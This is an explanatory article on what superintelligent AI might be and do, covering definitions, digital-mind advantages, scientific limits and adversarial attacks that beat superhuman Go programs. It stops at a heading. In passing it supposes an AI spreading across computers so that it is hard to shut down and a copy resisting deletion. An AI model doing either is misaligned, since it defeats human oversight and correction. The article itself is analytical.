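# What superintelligent AI might look and act like

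## What counts as a superintelligence

A superintelligence, often called artificial superintelligence or ASI, is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, including science, engineering, planning and dealing with people. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and the standard has risen since then. Early authors compared the machine with the cleverest individual, while researchers at Google DeepMind now compare it with an entire research field working for a decade.

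### From Good to Bostrom

Most later definitions of superintelligence descend from one by the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. In the best-known passage, reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to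 keep it under control.

Good's definition requires a machine to beat people at everything, but a machine that beat them only at designing AI could start the intelligence explosion. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely use vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's leading systems. He declined to guess what later machines would be made of, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. He also believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, whereas many later writers fear that doing so would threaten human survival.

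The current name and definition of superintelligence come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in almost every field, from creative work in science to wisdom and social ability. A machine that is brilliant at physics but helpless with people would therefore not qualify. Bostrom left open whether the intellect runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

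Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the term to a wide public. It defines a superintelligence as any intellect that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field they care about. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a blog post about the book, objects that Bostrom defines superintelligence without defining intelligence, and proposes defining intelligence as the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. The objection is a problem for anyone who wants to say how many times more intelligent than a person some machine is, but less so for Bostrom's definition, because one can check whether a system outperforms people at a wide range of tasks without first defining intelligence.

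### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The 2014 book also distinguishes three ways an intellect could be "super". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects working together. It is best at jobs that can be split into parts for different members to do at the same time, and its makers could improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, adds that such a system must also be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

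*Superintelligence 5* illustrates how the three forms differ with the task of finding one fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten ordinary people searching in parallel would probably find it only a little sooner than one. It is harder to say how much a better quality of mind would help, because quality has no obvious unit of measurement. Bostrom says the forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each handles well as it stands. He regards them as equal in "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. For instance, a fast mind could use its extra thinking time to design a better one.

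Existing companies, which Bostrom excluded from his definition of superintelligence in 1998, do not qualify as collective superintelligences either. A collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every existing thinking system across many very general domains, and existing organisations fall well short of that. They are often slower than their own members. When somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, for example, the chain that owns the shop can respond no faster than the employee at the door.

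### DeepMind's bar

"Smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans or what tools they have. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) try to specify both in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They chose groups because a single ASI might consist of millions of running copies, so comparing it with one person would mean little.

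To make the level concrete, they picture tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. An ASI reliably outperforms that group in perhaps a tenth of the time.

With 20,000 experts the sum runs as follows:

20,000 experts × 10 years = 200,000 person-years of work

10 years ÷ 10 = 1 year for the ASI

The system would thus do at least 200,000 person-years of expert work in a year, or about 550 person-years a day. That yearly output is equivalent to 5,000 forty-year careers.

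These figures specify the amount of work but not the method. In principle, 200,000 copies, each as fast and able as one expert, could supply the labour. But some steps of a hard problem depend on the results of others, and a well-coordinated human team will already have divided up the work that is easy to divide. To finish in one year instead of ten, the system would also have to complete the remaining sequence of steps about ten times faster, or find a shorter sequence. Meeting the bar therefore seems to require some mixture of Bostrom's three forms.

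The standard limits human experts to the tools of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. With unlimited access to technology, a group could meet any standard by building an ASI and using it to find the answer. Experts with 2010 tools could not do that within ten years. Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system counts as an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They rejected this test partly because it sets a higher bar and partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would have no role. Even if people could add no useful thinking, someone would still have to decide which results were worth having.

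No one could stage the contest that the report describes, so it is more useful for imagining superintelligence than for testing for it. It also helps when reading forecasts, because two forecasters who give different dates for "superintelligence" may have different systems in mind. A system could outclass the best human expert in every field, and so meet Bostrom's 1998 definition, but still fall far short of a coordinated field of 20,000.

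### General and narrow ability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the lower milestone, a term Genewein and colleagues use for a system roughly as able as the median human on most thinking tasks. A system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks, without surpassing them, would fall between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues treat these levels as regions on one continuous scale, for which they borrow a theoretical score that averages performance over every task a computer could in principle pose.

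A narrow system is not an ASI, however strong it is. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, each outperform people in only one domain. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* likewise treats breadth and level of ability as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate but general, which is why Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with them. DeepMind's stricter definition requires both breadth and human-level performance.

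Real AI systems do not improve evenly across fields. According to Genewein and colleagues, current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so the first AGI will be far better than people at many tasks from the start. There is also no reason for progress to pause at the human level, which the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel described to Musser as "an arbitrary point."

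Some definitions add a condition about goals. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an ASI as a system that surpasses people in virtually all domains and can potentially set its own goals. It is better to leave this condition out, because whether a superintelligence would have goals of its own is one of the main points in dispute.

### Goals, choices and training

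That dispute draws on a small vocabulary, some of it from philosophy and economics and some from the way companies build AI.

An agent is a system that chooses actions over time to bring about results. A person is an agent, and so is a program that books a trip by searching for flights, comparing prices and paying. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with another goal. For a student who wants to heal people, healing is the final goal, and passing a chemistry exam may be an instrumental one.

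A utility function assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it can compare actions by their expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one action is certain to lead to an outcome with utility 6, while another is equally likely to lead to an outcome with utility 10 or one with utility 0. The second action has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the first. Few people calculate like this, and it is an open question whether a superintelligence would.

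Today's leading AI systems are language models, which are very large networks of adjustable numbers that take in text and produce text. They have no utility function written by a programmer. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its numbers slightly each time to improve the prediction. Musser explains that doing this well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. It also takes skill at imitation, because the text comes from people of every kind. A character that the model has learned to simulate in this way is called a persona. The helpful assistant in a chatbot is one example.

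Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Developers can then connect the model to tools such as a web browser and let it work through many steps, which makes it an agent in the sense above. Researchers call a system aligned if its goals and conduct are what its makers intended, and misaligned otherwise. Misalignment is possible because a high score doesn't always mean the model did what its makers wanted.

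### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest AI systems in December 2026 are language models that work as agents, alone or in large groups. They outperform people in many kinds of intellectual work, but none meets DeepMind's bar for ASI. People disagree about whether any of them counts as AGI. OpenAI said in September that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its new model, Astra, whereas Joscha Bach, a veteran of the field, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power. Progress is fast and may be accelerating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on 5 November that the speed of improvement inside the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled since late 2025, mainly because of the use of AI agents in research. The computer scientist Ramez Naam replied that outsiders cannot verify this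 because much of the evidence is confidential. Forecasters have nonetheless brought their dates forward. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, and the forecasting group Sentinel expects superhuman AI around 2028. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes the period beyond AGI as a subject moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research.

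### Rival models

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about how a superintelligence would behave. They differ on where its goals would come from, if it had any, and how firmly those goals would govern its actions. The ideal maximiser has one utility function and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Other researchers expect a mind with odd drives, because training may instil a taste for things that merely happened to accompany high scores. If the human writing used in pretraining has more influence, the result might be a human-like character with recognisable motives. An erratic genius would solve problems that no person could, but it would act inconsistently, so its failures would look more like accidents than plans. The answering machine would respond to questions and have no goals of its own. A society of copies might have aims that depend as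 much on how its members organise themselves as on what any one of them wants.

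## What a digital mind can do that a human cannot, and what still limits it

The rival models differ about goals, but in all of them the superintelligence is a computer program. Engineers can stop a program, read out its exact state, move it and restart it, which nobody can do to a brain. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones. All six grow as computers improve, so the gap between people and AI could widen even if the AI's design stayed the same.

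### Six advantages

A digital mind can take in and give out information very quickly. Today's language models can read several books in seconds. A human manager relies on summaries, whereas an AI manager could read every report in the company, reply to each employee individually and do without most layers of deputies. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence sees a possible drawback to this speed. People communicate so slowly, compared with how much they can process, that they have to form simple, deep models of the world. A machine without that pressure might never form such models, or might form very different ones.

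A digital mind can also think faster, either because each step takes less time or because more steps happen at once. Modern transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024), which argues that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. Machines would not necessarily think ten million times faster, because a single thought takes many switching steps. But even a much smaller advantage would let a system draft and reject hundreds of replies before a person expected an answer. Programs can also slow down or stop, so an AI on a long space voyage could pause for decades and resume mid-thought.

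Working memory, the information a mind can use at one moment, is small in people and could be enormous in a machine. A human programmer looks at one part of a large program at a time and keeps notes about the rest. A system that held the whole program in working memory could see immediately that a change in one file would break something in another. Current models have memorised large parts of the internet but still struggle with tasks that involve very long texts.

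An AI can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while running. It might move to a faster machine or spread its parts over several sites. It could also leave a computer that began to fail. Anyone who wanted to switch it off would have to know everywhere it was running.

Copying preserves memories as well as code, so each copy starts with everything the original has learned. An AI could save a backup before a dangerous task and restore it if the task went badly, losing only what it had learned since the backup. Marcus Hutter imagined a society of digital minds in a virtual world in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), and Genewein and colleagues note that "death" might involve almost no loss there. An AI in that position might delete one of its copies as casually as a person closes a document, depending on its goals. A system that cared only about finishing a project would need just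 one surviving copy, while a system that wanted a particular copy to keep running might resist deletion even with a perfect backup.

Finally, copies can pool what they learn. When one surgeon masters a new operation, other surgeons still need long practice to learn it. Digital systems can record and replay experiences, and identical copies can average the changes that learning makes to their networks. One copy's mistake could change how a million copies act the next day. Learning from recordings does not always work, because a recording of someone else's actions may contain too little information about cause and effect to teach a system how to act.

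### A year in under four days

Suppose that a digital mind thinks 100 times faster than a person. It completes a year of thinking in 365 ÷ 100 = 3.65 days, and a forty-year career in 146 days. Now suppose that it has to develop a drug, which takes a year of human thought and then a six-month laboratory trial that no simulation can replace:

Person: 365 days of thought + 182.5 days of trial = 547.5 days

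Fast mind: 3.65 days of thought + 182.5 days of trial = 186.15 days

The fast mind thinks 100 times faster but finishes about 2.9 times sooner. Even infinitely fast thinking would only raise that figure to 3. The wait for the result would amount to fifty years at its thinking speed, though the mind could pause or work on something else.

More copies of a digital mind help if trials can run side by side. If testing a drug takes six months, a hundred copies with enough laboratory space could test a hundred drugs in that time. More copies cannot shorten a series of trials in which each design depends on the previous result. Better thinking might still reduce the number of trials, for example by learning more from old data or choosing more promising drugs.

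Isomorphic Labs, a drug company headed by Google DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, is a real example. It split off from DeepMind in 2021 to make commercial use of AI systems such as AlphaFold. In February 2026 the company reported that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest problems in predicting how drug molecules bind to proteins. Yet in October it was still preparing its first application to test a drug in people, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻. Some of those five years went into building the company and its software, so they don't measure laboratory delay alone.

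### From one copy to billions

The number of copies depends on computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective" computing power, which counts better software as though it were extra hardware. If a new method needs a third of the computation, the same machines can do three times as much. The estimate multiplies three yearly growth rates:

1.5 (computation per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (efficiency of the software) = 11.25

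They round this down to tenfold growth a year. At that rate, effective computing power would multiply by 10 billion in ten years. For every copy of an AI that can run today, its owners could then run 10 billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

Spending growth is the hardest part to sustain, because ten years of it would multiply annual investment by about 9,500. Without spending growth, the other two factors give 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. Genewein and colleagues round this down to a fourfold fall each year in the cost of a fixed piece of AI work.

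| Years from now | Effective computing power, growing tenfold a year | Cost of a job that costs $1 billion today, falling fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times today's | $62.5 million |
| 4 | 10,000 times | $3.9 million |
| 6 | 1 million times | $244,000 |
| 8 | 100 million times | $15,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion times | $950 |

These figures are for copies of today's systems. A more capable AI may need far more computation per copy, and its owners may prefer to run fewer copies at higher speed or use the computing power for training. The true rate could also be higher than tenfold. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate from the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year.

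### Limits that more thinking cannot remove

Some limits come from physics. No signal travels faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only so much information. Even at light speed, a signal takes at least 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth, which would feel like seven seconds to a mind that ran 100 times faster than ours. Building things also takes time, energy and materials, however good the design.

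Other limits come from missing information. A superintelligence can't deduce a fact that has left no trace in anything it can observe, though it may make a better guess than a person could. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If the error doubles every day, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

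Even perfect measurements would not always be enough to predict what a system will do. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* describes a problem called computational irreducibility. Someone who knows all of a system's rules may still have to work through every step to find its future state. In that case, a forecaster can predict the state before it occurs only by computing the steps faster than they happen.

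Mathematics also limits what a digital mind can do. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Many other problems are solvable in principle, but every known method takes impossibly long on large examples. But some of these presumed barriers are unproven. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's systems produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any method for solving a standard type of logic puzzle must be.

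### Why limits rarely rule out a feat

Knowing these limits does little to help predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or unify physics. Genewein and colleagues explain why with the example of chess. Provably perfect play would require searching a game tree too large for any foreseeable computer, so even a superintelligence will not achieve it. But chess programs play extremely well by searching a tiny fraction of the tree and judging positions by approximate rules, so we can't predict who will win a game from the fact that perfect play is out of reach.

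Approximate solutions are good enough for many other practical problems too. A delivery company does not need the shortest possible route for its vans, and a doctor does not need to predict every molecule in a patient. To prove that a useful feat is impossible, theorists would have to rule out good approximations as well as exact solutions, and they know much less about approximations. Often they can learn how good an approximation can be only by finding one and running it.

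### How far thought alone can go

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts that a superintelligence would master new technology quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, argues that human brains are poorly suited to science because evolution did not optimise them for it and the width of the birth canal limited their size. Developers, by contrast, can sometimes give an AI ten times more computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. The institute also points to Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. One system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days.

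Go is a favourable example, though. The program could play itself millions of times because the rules are simple and a computer can apply them exactly. Nobody can simulate a human body or an economy that accurately.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet, and expect society to have time to adapt. A laboratory may invent a method in a day, but hospitals and factories still have to test it, pay for it and reorganise their work around it, and better thinking speeds up only some of those steps.

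The philosopher David Thorstad doubts a different part of the argument, the intelligence explosion, partly because research gets harder as a field matures. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that if effective computing power grew tenfold a year, an owner could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. Those researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

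In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to make decades of progress in years or months. They argue that even if AI improved at half its recent rate, AI systems could come to contribute more to technology than all human researchers, and then increase that contribution a millionfold within a decade.

Results from 2026 fit both camps' views, but in different fields. AI systems translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. They also solved famous problems in mathematics. This was much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison would suggest. But a computer can check an answer in software or mathematics almost immediately, whereas Isomorphic Labs has to wait for results from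 living cells and patients. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on rapid progress in the physical sciences, where the evidence is weaker.

### The abstraction barrier

At a more basic level, current AI may be unable to form new scientific concepts at all. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, calls this possible limit the abstraction barrier. Language models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. The models may be excellent at recombining those concepts but unable to create comparable ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, without calculus or any concept of universal gravitation.

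Lerchner's reasons are partly philosophical. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that computation is a description of a physical process, and that a conscious being must decide which physical states count as which symbols. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop, 2026) defends a similar position and traces it to earlier critics of AI, but leaves open the possibility of artificial consciousness. Even if both papers are right about consciousness, the barrier does not clearly follow. *The Abstraction Fallacy* accepts that AI can simulate consciousness, and a simulated physicist's equations could predict an eclipse as accurately as a real physicist's.

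Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind reaches a similar conclusion in *LLMs can't jump* without relying on consciousness. The paper distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by induction, and he could not deduce its starting assumptions because deduction itself requires assumptions. Zahavy argues that language models could plausibly do the deductions but lack a mechanism for the "jump" to the assumptions. Zahavy proposes giving AI realistic internal models of the physical world, so this barrier would apply to one type of system and not to digital minds in general.

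Even if an insurmountable barrier kept each copy of an AI near human level, superintelligence might still be possible, because millions of fast copies might collectively outperform any human organisation.

### Hassabis's test

Hassabis has proposed a test for AGI in which developers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). This is a demanding standard, since almost every physicist of 1911 would have failed.

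Several groups tried smaller versions in 2026. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it physical findings from the period and the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. One of its answers about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light particles, but the model did not develop the idea further, and most of its attempts failed.

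It is difficult to keep later knowledge out of a model trained on old text. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model from text written before 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can recall an event from after its cut-off date, later text has leaked into its training data. Failure to recall later events is evidence against a leak only when the model is good at recalling earlier ones.

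These "vintage" models are also small. Sloan (2026) describes Levine's model, Talkie, as the largest so far in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*. It learned from 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, while some public collections of modern text contain three trillion. Sloan also reports that Talkie failed to learn modern programming properly, but its small size may explain this as much as any barrier does.

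Modern models have plenty of data but already know the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether disguising the history solves this problem. A language model saw pairs of rival explanations from five episodes, two of them invented, and had to choose the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right 87% of the time when the episodes were recognisable. After the experimenters replaced all the names, it was right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. It still got relativity right every time because the formula made the episode recognisable.

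Another experiment did not rely on history. In July 2026, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on several imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. 张 reports that the model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. This fits a wider pattern described in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026). Human physics moved from predicting patterns towards universal theories, while prominent AI work has moved from finding explicit equations towards systems that predict very accurately without a clear theory.

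The mathematical results of 2026 are more favourable to AI. In May an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the literature. Other AI systems constructed a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and proposed a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the power of quantum computers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI theorem-proving has so far mostly combined familiar ideas or explored existing frameworks, whereas relativity created a new one.

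The Erdős result is evidence against the strictest version of the abstraction barrier, which holds that AI trained on human text cannot form new concepts. It is still unknown whether such a system could replace the basic concepts of a whole science, because nobody has run Hassabis's test with a powerful model whose training data leaves out the answer.

A system that passed would still need observations to confirm its theory. Einstein could immediately check general relativity against existing records of Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory did not fully explain. But he had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to confirm his prediction that the Sun bends starlight, and thinking faster would not have shortened the wait.

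## What superhuman skill looks like from outside

People would see only the actions of a mind with these advantages, and the results. Judging by systems that already outperform people in one field, the results would be much easier to predict than the actions. People can sometimes learn from those systems, which also make mistakes that no human expert would make.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

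The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point about chess. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all.

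The weaker player can still predict who will win. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) compares this to a friend driving a passenger to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict which way the car will turn next, but is confident they will reach the airport, because the friend wants to get there and knows the way. Similarly, someone who barely plays chess can't say how Kasparov's next move would differ from an ordinary grandmaster's, but can predict that Kasparov will win.

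Arbital uses an imaginary opponent to show where this confidence comes from. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. The imaginary opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

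You would also react differently to a surprise. If RandomBlue makes a move that looks bad, the move probably is bad, and you expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, it has rated that move above the one you expected, so you should conclude that you misjudged the position and are in more trouble than you thought.

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* replied that there is nothing mysterious about this. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will switch on without knowing the weather and how many people will be in the room. The reader is right that a system doesn't need great intelligence to be predictable in this way, but greater intelligence lets it get around a wider range of obstacles.

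### What the argument does not support

The prediction depends on knowing the system's goal and having good reason to think the system can achieve it. In chess, the rules define the goal, and past results are evidence of ability. A superintelligence's goal is one of the main things in dispute. Arbital suggests that observers might still learn something without knowing the goal. If people found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for.

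The argument also gives no reason to think that a superintelligence could do everything. In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even the cleverest possible player can't beat a careful child. Arbital accepts that the argument may fail in very simple, closed domains like this one. More complicated settings can also have hopeless positions. In chess, a world champion with only a king and a pawn would lose to a competent amateur with a full set of pieces.

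Some descriptions of superintelligence go well beyond what the argument supports. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) speculates that a superintelligence might discover a pattern of buzzes and hums that puts anyone who hears it into a suggestible trance. It admits that this sounds silly, but adds that nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions. The comparison is a fair warning against ruling things out because they sound strange, but it isn't evidence that such a sound exists, and if none exists, no amount of intelligence will find it. Genewein and colleagues likewise stress that an ASI would not be omnipotent, even if AI progress continued far beyond the human level.

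### Move 37

The best-known public example of superhuman skill came in March 2016, when AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when professionals usually play on the third or fourth. Commentators at first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind later said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. The stone proved useful much later in the game, which AlphaGo won.

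*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) offers an explanation for why AlphaGo's strength was so hard to see. AlphaGo was built to maximise its chance of winning, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, so it did not need to build the visible lead that people associate with strong play. Professionals thought Lee was level or ahead in games he may have been steadily losing. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who thought they had spotted a mistake by AlphaGo should assume the error was their own.

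Then AlphaGo played strangely in the fourth game and lost. Yudkowsky conceded in an added note that the loss at least partly invalidated his article. He wrote that the program was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its odd-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were bad. He still thought his advice held for chess, where programs had passed this stage years earlier.

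An observer can struggle to tell a brilliant move from a blunder when it is made, because both can look equally odd. A good record also makes it tempting to assume that every odd move is brilliant.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People may be able to learn some of the ideas such a program uses. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for new chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself, without human instruction.

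AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers mathematically for patterns that might correspond to concepts. They kept only the concepts that another AI could learn and that contained information absent from human games. For each one, they chose chess positions that illustrated it, together with AlphaZero's solutions.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions of this kind before and after a learning phase, and all four did better afterwards. In the 2025 journal version, Schut and colleagues called the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with unusual puzzles. The study also doesn't show that club players could learn the same ideas.

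Other research suggests that strong chess networks may become less human-like as they process a position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Still, the grandmasters' results suggest that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts.

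### How amateurs' tricks beat superhuman Go programs

Go programs are now much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, yet some lose to strategies that a human beginner could defeat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but during games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

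The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked it with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass and trained a new attacker.

The new attacker found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

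This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million possibilities before each move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs. Ranking Go players by overall strength therefore doesn't always predict who will win, and it is less reliable when one player has been searching for a particular weakness in the other.

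People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding examples of the cyclic attack to its training. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it found a variation that worked. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested newer versions of KataGo and two further defences. The table gives results for cyclic attacks. "Search" is the number of possibilities that KataGo examined before each move. Tseng and colleagues consider the December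 2023 version superhuman when its search is about 64 or more.

| Version of KataGo | Defence | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Examples of the attack in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More training of the same kind | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | More training of the same kind | 65,536 | 27% |
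| May 2024 | Examples of newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' own version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows involve different attackers, so a higher figure doesn't mean the later version was weaker. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary for general readers.

In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternately trained KataGo against an attacker and the attacker against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended version, beat it in 81% of games at a lower search setting. To check whether KataGo's design was the cause, the researchers also built a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. Cyclic attacks beat that program too. They now suspect self-play training, because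 a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter positions that expose its blind spots.

They also found an unrelated weakness. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at a modest but still superhuman search setting.

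The weakness therefore still existed in May 2024, in the newest version the team tested. It is unclear whether later versions still have it.

### Brilliant and unreliable at once

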